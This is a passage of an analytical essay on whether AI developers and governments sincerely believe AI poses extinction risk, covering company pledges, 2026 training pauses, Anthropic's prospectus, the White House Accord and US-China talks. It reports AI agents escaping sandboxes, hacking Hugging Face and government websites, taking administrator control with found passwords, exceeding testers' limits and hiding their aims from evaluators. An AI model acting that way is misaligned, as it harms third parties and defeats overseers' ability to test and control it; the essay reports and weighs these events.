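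*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened the policy gradually and that "every step happened at a higher valuation". In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". A year later SaferAI cut the score to 1.7. In February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion.

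The link with valuation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that any change to the policy, even a tightening, would have come at a higher valuation than the last. The falling grades are better evidence that the policy got weaker, though they don't explain why. The Effective Altruism Forum post lists further commitments that Anthropic removed, such as planning in advance for a pause and setting the safeguards for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. It says the company didn't openly admit to these changes. If that is right, it counts against the company, because someone who honestly thought a promise had become counterproductive would have no reason to hide dropping it.

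The episode also makes such promises weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that can cancel its own pledge gives up nothing by making it. People who took the 2023 promise as proof should have given it little more weight than a speech.

### The 2026 pauses

Both companies did stop some work in 2026, after dropping or never having made a promise to do so.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
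|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training to prepare models for release | Two weeks | Tighter safety rules after the Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Some tests that gave models internet access | Several weeks | Stricter rules for testing |
| September to October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | About a month | A model had gained limited internet access |
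| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | More time to meet its safety criteria |
| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Stronger safeguards, with no incident behind the delay |

OpenAI paused training in September after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training had restarted by 24 October. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

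These decisions cost OpenAI some money, but probably not much by its standards. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. If all that growth depended on new models, a one-month delay would cost the company a little over half a billion dollars for each month it remained behind schedule. OpenAI was then hoping for a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

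Recent incidents are enough to explain OpenAI's pauses, whether or not its leaders believe AI could cause extinction. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the research group Transluce found that they had also hacked American and Australian government websites. Any company would stop a product that did this, just as an airline that considers flying very safe still grounds its planes after an engine fails. Victims could sue, and a second attack would look much worse in court if the company already knew about the first. Suppose leaders who believed in the extinction risk would have paused after these incidents with probability 0.95, and leaders who didn't would have paused with probability 0.85. An observer who began with even odds should then be only 53 per cent confident that OpenAI's leaders believe in the risk.

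The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly weak evidence, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. If anything, it supports Zuckerberg's claim that companies already have commercial reasons to hold back unsafe models.

OpenAI also moved people into safety and alignment research. The time its researchers recorded on this work rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. This was a real change for a company that had given its superalignment team so little computing power. But it followed an embarrassing failure, so it too is consistent with a company protecting itself.

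Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios investigation based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies were considering keeping future models inside their laboratories, or stopping the training of still more advanced ones. Stopping training would be stronger evidence that a company takes the risk seriously. A company that withholds a model loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one faster than its rivals, and a company that stops training gives up that advantage as well. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

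### Offers to slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", at no cost, because it committed them to nothing.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News. He proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, an agreement among developers about pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. The Indian Express lists Musk and Hassabis among those who agreed that development should slow.

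Amodei offered to slow down if every other company did too, and Zuckerberg refused within three days. In a phone call with Trump that he took on stage at a conference, Huang agreed that there had been too much alarm about AI. He also said companies could choose their own pace. Someone who didn't believe in the risk could have made Amodei's offer, knowing that another company was sure to refuse and that he would never have to honour it. But someone who did believe in the risk would also have made the offer conditional, since a slowdown by one company might achieve little.

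More detailed offers could have helped distinguish sincere companies from cynical ones. A company could publish a signed commitment to halve the computing power it uses for training as soon as two named rivals did the same, and let outsiders check its electricity bills. A company that didn't want to slow down would hesitate to sign that, because the rivals might accept. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered anything so specific in September.

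Zuckerberg's and Huang's refusals are even weaker evidence of what they believe. Someone who honestly thinks the danger is small would refuse to slow down, and so would someone who is privately afraid but wants the profits. The Korea Times reports that Huang has since left Nvidia. Nvidia later bought shares in Anthropic before Anthropic went public, so it expected to profit from a developer whose warnings Huang had dismissed.

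One objection to the commitment to evaluators was that Anthropic and OpenAI would choose them. This matters a great deal if a company can keep looking until it finds an evaluator who is satisfied. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five evaluators has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing it. The model would pass 30 per cent of the time if a regulator picked one evaluator at random, but 83 per cent of the time if the company could hire all five and publish only the most favourable report.

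Evaluators also have no agreed standard to apply. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI has nothing like the universal safety tests for restaurants or aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times. However, evaluators don't always protect the companies they work for. Transluce had tested OpenAI's models but still revealed the attacks on government websites. It is unclear how many evaluators would do this if the company they embarrassed could decline to hire them again.

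### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A week later, OpenAI disclosed its own confidential filing but said it had not settled on a date for going public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has since called going public this year "ill-advised", and OpenAI now expects to list in 2027. OpenAI's prospectus remains confidential, so the public can't yet see whether it mentions extinction.

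Anthropic warns of existential risk from AI systems that people misuse or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy, and says that some of its staff share the concern. It discusses loss of control in more detail. Models might act at scale without human intervention, and they have become better at hiding their aims from testers, so the company's ability to measure their safety "may decline", as Nolan reports. Models also write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, which a misaligned model could sabotage. No single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophe.

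Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to take administrator control, then read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is nearly 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of the one in Meta's.

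Even a company that privately dismissed the danger would have included many of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus for legal reasons, so their tone is more informative than their length. If talk of extinction sells shares, as some critics think, Anthropic should sound most alarming in the document it uses to sell them. But Mowshowitz, who complained that the prospectus played the danger down, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and makes most safety problems sound routine. This is some evidence against the critics' theory, but also some evidence that Anthropic softens its message when alarm might cost it money.

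Investors' estimates of Anthropic's worth were around $2 trillion in mid-August, before the September warnings, and still as high as $2 trillion in early October. They fell to about $1.5 trillion after the company briefed investors on its finances later that month. Revenue growth had slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The estimates are rough and come from different sources, but they also suggest that investors cared more about sales than about warnings.

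Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November for $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Shares closed at about $97, valuing the company at $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised to issue.

The prospectus also shows some of what affects Anthropic's freedom to slow down. Its founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't force Amodei to hurry. The company's spending commitments are a more serious constraint. It has promised to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers whatever happens to its business, and close to $900 billion including agreements it could cancel. Someone who believed in the risk and expected to need a long pause would think hard before signing contracts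 that make pausing so expensive, but might sign anyway, because a developer without enough computing power would soon lose any influence over the race.

Even so, Anthropic could afford to wait for some time. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the share sale added $81 billion. Mowshowitz cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that it owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years. Equal instalments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so its savings would cover between three and five years of payments with no revenue. It could also keep selling its existing models while it paused the training of new ones.

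Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. But on Mowshowitz's reading, it also tells them it must use AI to improve AI or lose to those rivals. He concluded in October that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own.

### Anthropic's delay after the sale

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, announcing that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safer, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic continued smaller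 experiments, which will recover some of the lost time.

The delay is better evidence of belief than OpenAI's pauses because no accident forced it. Its cost is uncertain but could be large. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45 per cent a quarter, and all that growth depends on new models, a six-week delay would cut revenue by about 16 per cent. On third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, that is about $2.6 billion for every quarter the company remains behind. The founders' stake of about 10 per cent is worth roughly $150 billion at the sale price, so a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost them $1.5 billion.

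The real cost is probably lower, since Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve paying customers and has often been short of computing power. It was also in a good position to wait. Mowshowitz thought it clearly had the best model on the market in October, and its February policy said it would delay only if it was ahead. A self-deceiver could accept a delay of this size and still reject one that threatened her company's lead. A cynic would have had less reason to announce it, especially after the company had sold its shares to the public.

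This timing also counts against the theory that Amodei warned about AI in September to sell shares in November. Someone doing that should have become quieter after the sale, but he asked for stricter rules. He wants federal law to require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Licensing the testers would partly answer the complaint about companies choosing friendly evaluators.

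These proposals reverse Anthropic's 2024 position in California, where it objected to enforcement before harm had occurred. Two years of more capable models and several break-ins could have sincerely changed its mind. A critic who suspects regulatory capture would point out that Anthropic can now afford almost any test. Which developers the law covers would help decide between these explanations, because someone sincerely worried about the risk would have no reason to burden companies whose models are too weak to be dangerous.

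Altman and Brockman replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until someone finds a reliable way to control them. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra five days before Pachocki's statement, and none of the three men promised to stop training. Brockman, who helped fund Leading the Future's campaign against the author of a state safety law, could easily show that he means what he proposed by asking the committee to support a national safety law.

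## What governments said and did

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The United States and China both signed, two weeks after Washington tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Their signatures are some evidence that the two rivals recognised a shared interest in preventing disaster. But the signatories promised only research and further meetings, and the declaration doesn't mention extinction.

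Some leaders used stronger language in their own speeches. In September, von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. In October, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. These remarks carried little political risk, since neither leader was proposing to stop AI development and Sunak was about to host the summit.

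### From safety to opportunity

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. China, India, the EU and dozens of other countries signed a closing statement mostly about access to AI, sustainability and jobs. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the statement left out hard questions about national security.

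Von der Leyen announced a plan at the summit to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, and said the race was far from over. Three months later she told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it the following year. Someone who took the extinction warning seriously in 2023 should have found this alarming, but she was now talking mainly about investment, as European governments grew more afraid of falling behind American and Chinese companies.

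European law has changed less than her speeches. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents to the Commission. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules on uses such as recruitment software.

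Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025, and that July his administration published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*. Despite its title, the plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, which makes the models' behaviour hard to predict. It calls for research on controlling AI and for government tests of the national security risks.

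A Chinese government standards committee warned in 2024 that AI might one day seek power and try to seize control from humans. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China still aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but has not yet passed a law to do so. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still tests frontier models and studies loss of control.

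### Trump's reasons

On 10 September 2026, the week Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He was worried about losing to China. Constantin (*Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026) adds that Trump put the American lead at about a year, which he said was "considered a lot".

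The following Monday, as AI shares fell, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigation of his campaign's ties to Russia. According to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy"*, he also asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) reports that he told Huang by phone that data centres were "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and that critics of AI were helping people who wanted it to fail, possibly including China.

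These are reasons for not wanting to slow down, and they are almost no evidence of how likely extinction is. In terms of the two-state game, Trump has argued that winning is very valuable and losing would be terrible, but not that the risk of catastrophe is small. His own figure also weakens the argument about China, because a country with a year's lead could pause for three months and still be well ahead, unless its rival caught up unusually fast during the pause.

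Vance has made the argument about China without denying the danger. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States would pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be enslaved by Chinese-run AI. That position is coherent even if the risk is large. But a president who adopted it would have to tell frightened voters that he was accepting some chance of their deaths to beat China. He wouldn't have to tell them that if he believed the danger was a hoax, which is a good reason to be suspicious of that belief.

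### What an honest low estimate would look like

Trump may honestly believe that the risk is negligible, as do many people with no stake in his policies, including most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. He may also know little about the arguments, or he may have wanted to calm investors on a bad day for the stock market. His words are consistent with all of these explanations, so his and his officials' behavior is better evidence.

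An official who sincerely thought the risk was low would still want cheap precautions. Suppose Trump privately put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000. In a population of about 340 million, the expected loss would be 34,000 American lives. That is close to the number who die on the country's roads each year, and road safety has its own federal agency. To have no concerns, he would need a far lower estimate, although politicians often tell reporters that a small risk is no risk.

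She would also want to see test results, since they would probably prove her right. The administration does fairly well here, because its intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. But outsiders can't tell what officials learn from the tests or whether it has changed anyone's mind. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to clear up confusion over its rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules remain secret.

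A policymaker's estimate of the risk from AI shouldn't change just because their interests do. In February 2024, when Donald Trump was a candidate, he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". He has since built much of his economic policy around data centres. Over the same period, models have become more capable and have broken into other organisations' computers, so new evidence can't easily explain why he became less worried. But his example in 2024 was a fake video of himself endorsing a product, so he may never have been worried about extinction.

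It would be more revealing to ask officials how likely an AI takeover is if China builds superintelligence first. An official might reasonably fear Chinese domination more than American domination, but an AI that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it. If she thought a takeover by a Chinese AI was plausible but the same risk from an American one was absurd, she would need to explain why American engineers are so much better at controlling AI. Trump could also say in advance what would change his mind, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers and resisting deletion.

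### Officials who want regulation

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes both statements.

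Ansari's position was politically convenient too. Most Americans opposed energy-intensive data centres, according to NDTV, and her party had just won the midterm elections with candidates who were wary of them. Wang's essay also supports her alarm better than her call for a ban, since he called on researchers to change course. On the other hand, she represents part of Phoenix, where TSMC makes AI chips, so a pause could eliminate jobs near her voters. To judge her sincerity, we would want to know whether she held this view before it was popular, and what evidence would persuade her that a ban was unnecessary.

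Governments that favour regulation often expect most of the burden to fall on foreigners. Constantin reports that the European Commission called for global rules in September 2026. Europe has few frontier developers, so a worldwide limit would mainly hold back American companies and their Chinese rivals. If China is a year behind, a limit would also suit it by giving it time to catch up.

In signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, France, Germany and Italy accepted that general-purpose AI models could cause a catastrophe. Within weeks, they asked their EU partners to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation. The EU adopted binding rules anyway. The three governments may have sincerely thought that the rules were premature, but France also had the promising start-up Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and binding rules might have slowed both companies.

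### The White House Accord

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a one-page agreement on AI safety with six executives: Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai of Google. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company promises four layers of control:

- technical controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems
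- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports Trump's view that the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed method of testing. Customers or investors might sue a company that misled them by falsely claiming to follow the accord, but they would first have to discover that the claim was false, and the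 auditors report to the company's own board.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that voluntary promises might not be enough. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes their statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did so and added penalties, the accord would be a reasonable start.

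The accord is weak evidence of what its signatories believe. Amodei thinks AI might kill everyone and Huang calls that idea irresponsible, yet both could sign it honestly. Amodei had already promised to let in outside evaluators, and any software company would want to stop its products from hacking third parties. Nadella and Bezos attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, which is also weak evidence of their beliefs because signing committed a company to so little.

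Trump's signature doesn't necessarily contradict his "hoax" posts, since he can think a robot takeover absurd and still worry about hackers and biological weapons. At the signing he repeated his argument about the race and added that there would probably be no second place.

### The dialogue with China

Four days earlier, Trump had finished a summit in Washington with Xi Jinping, China's president. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American account of their agreement. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

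China's account closely matches the US one. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, talks in November and a channel for incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The similarity matters more than this difference because each government told its own public that it would discuss the dangers of AI with its main rival.

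American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they did not meet again for a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to be useful, both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and employ technical staff to do it. He thought one likely reason to notify would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia. The White House Accord doesn't meet the first requirement, because its signatories promised to fix problems but not to report them to the government.

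On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the US side in talks with China, said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, in remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

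The leaders discussed AI within the promised time, but it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Neither Bessent's comments nor the Chinese account describes officials comparing their tests or sharing incident reports. Both sides pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

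Trump's position was unclear that week. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But at the regional summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". He may have meant that each country should write its own rules. If so, he was rejecting the kind of agreement needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

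### Comparing the record with a shared interest in survival

If governments believed in the danger and were acting on a shared interest in avoiding it, we would expect them to set limits that each side can check, share reports of accidents and pay for safety research. The table compares these predictions with what existed by the end of November 2026.

| Prediction | What exists | What is missing |
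|---|---|---|
| Verifiable limits on building superintelligence | Nothing between the United States and China; EU rules for companies that sell models there | A limit on training, inspectors and penalties |
| Shared incident reports | An agreement to set up a channel | An agreed trigger, and any known use of the channel |
| Shared safety tests | A stated plan to exchange testing practices | A published exchange |
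| Human control of weapons | The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and a spoken understanding from Shenzhen | A written text covering other weapons, and a way to check compliance |
| Spending on safety | Government institutes that test models | Budgets on the scale of the industry, and a joint American and Chinese programme |

Government funding for AI safety has been small. Britain began its work on frontier AI safety with £100 million in 2023, and Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $10 million in revenue every 80 minutes.

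The steps that governments have taken would make sense even if no official believed AI could cause human extinction. A government that feared only hackers or an accidental war would still want an incident channel and human control of weapons. In September, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, complained that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order and singled out American models for their hacking capabilities, which reflects fear of a rival with better tools. A limit on training the most capable models would be much stronger evidence that governments feared losing control of AI, but the two leading states have not agreed on one.

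The two governments' failure to agree on a limit doesn't prove that they have no shared interest, because a prisoner's dilemma could also keep them from agreeing. Cooperation can also take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By that precedent, an incident channel is a normal first step. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect, governments won't have nine years to agree on limits.

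The US government has shown that it can restrict AI development when it wants to. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from remotely accessing certain advanced chips and servers. The chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and they are detailed and legally enforceable, unlike anything in the White House Accord.
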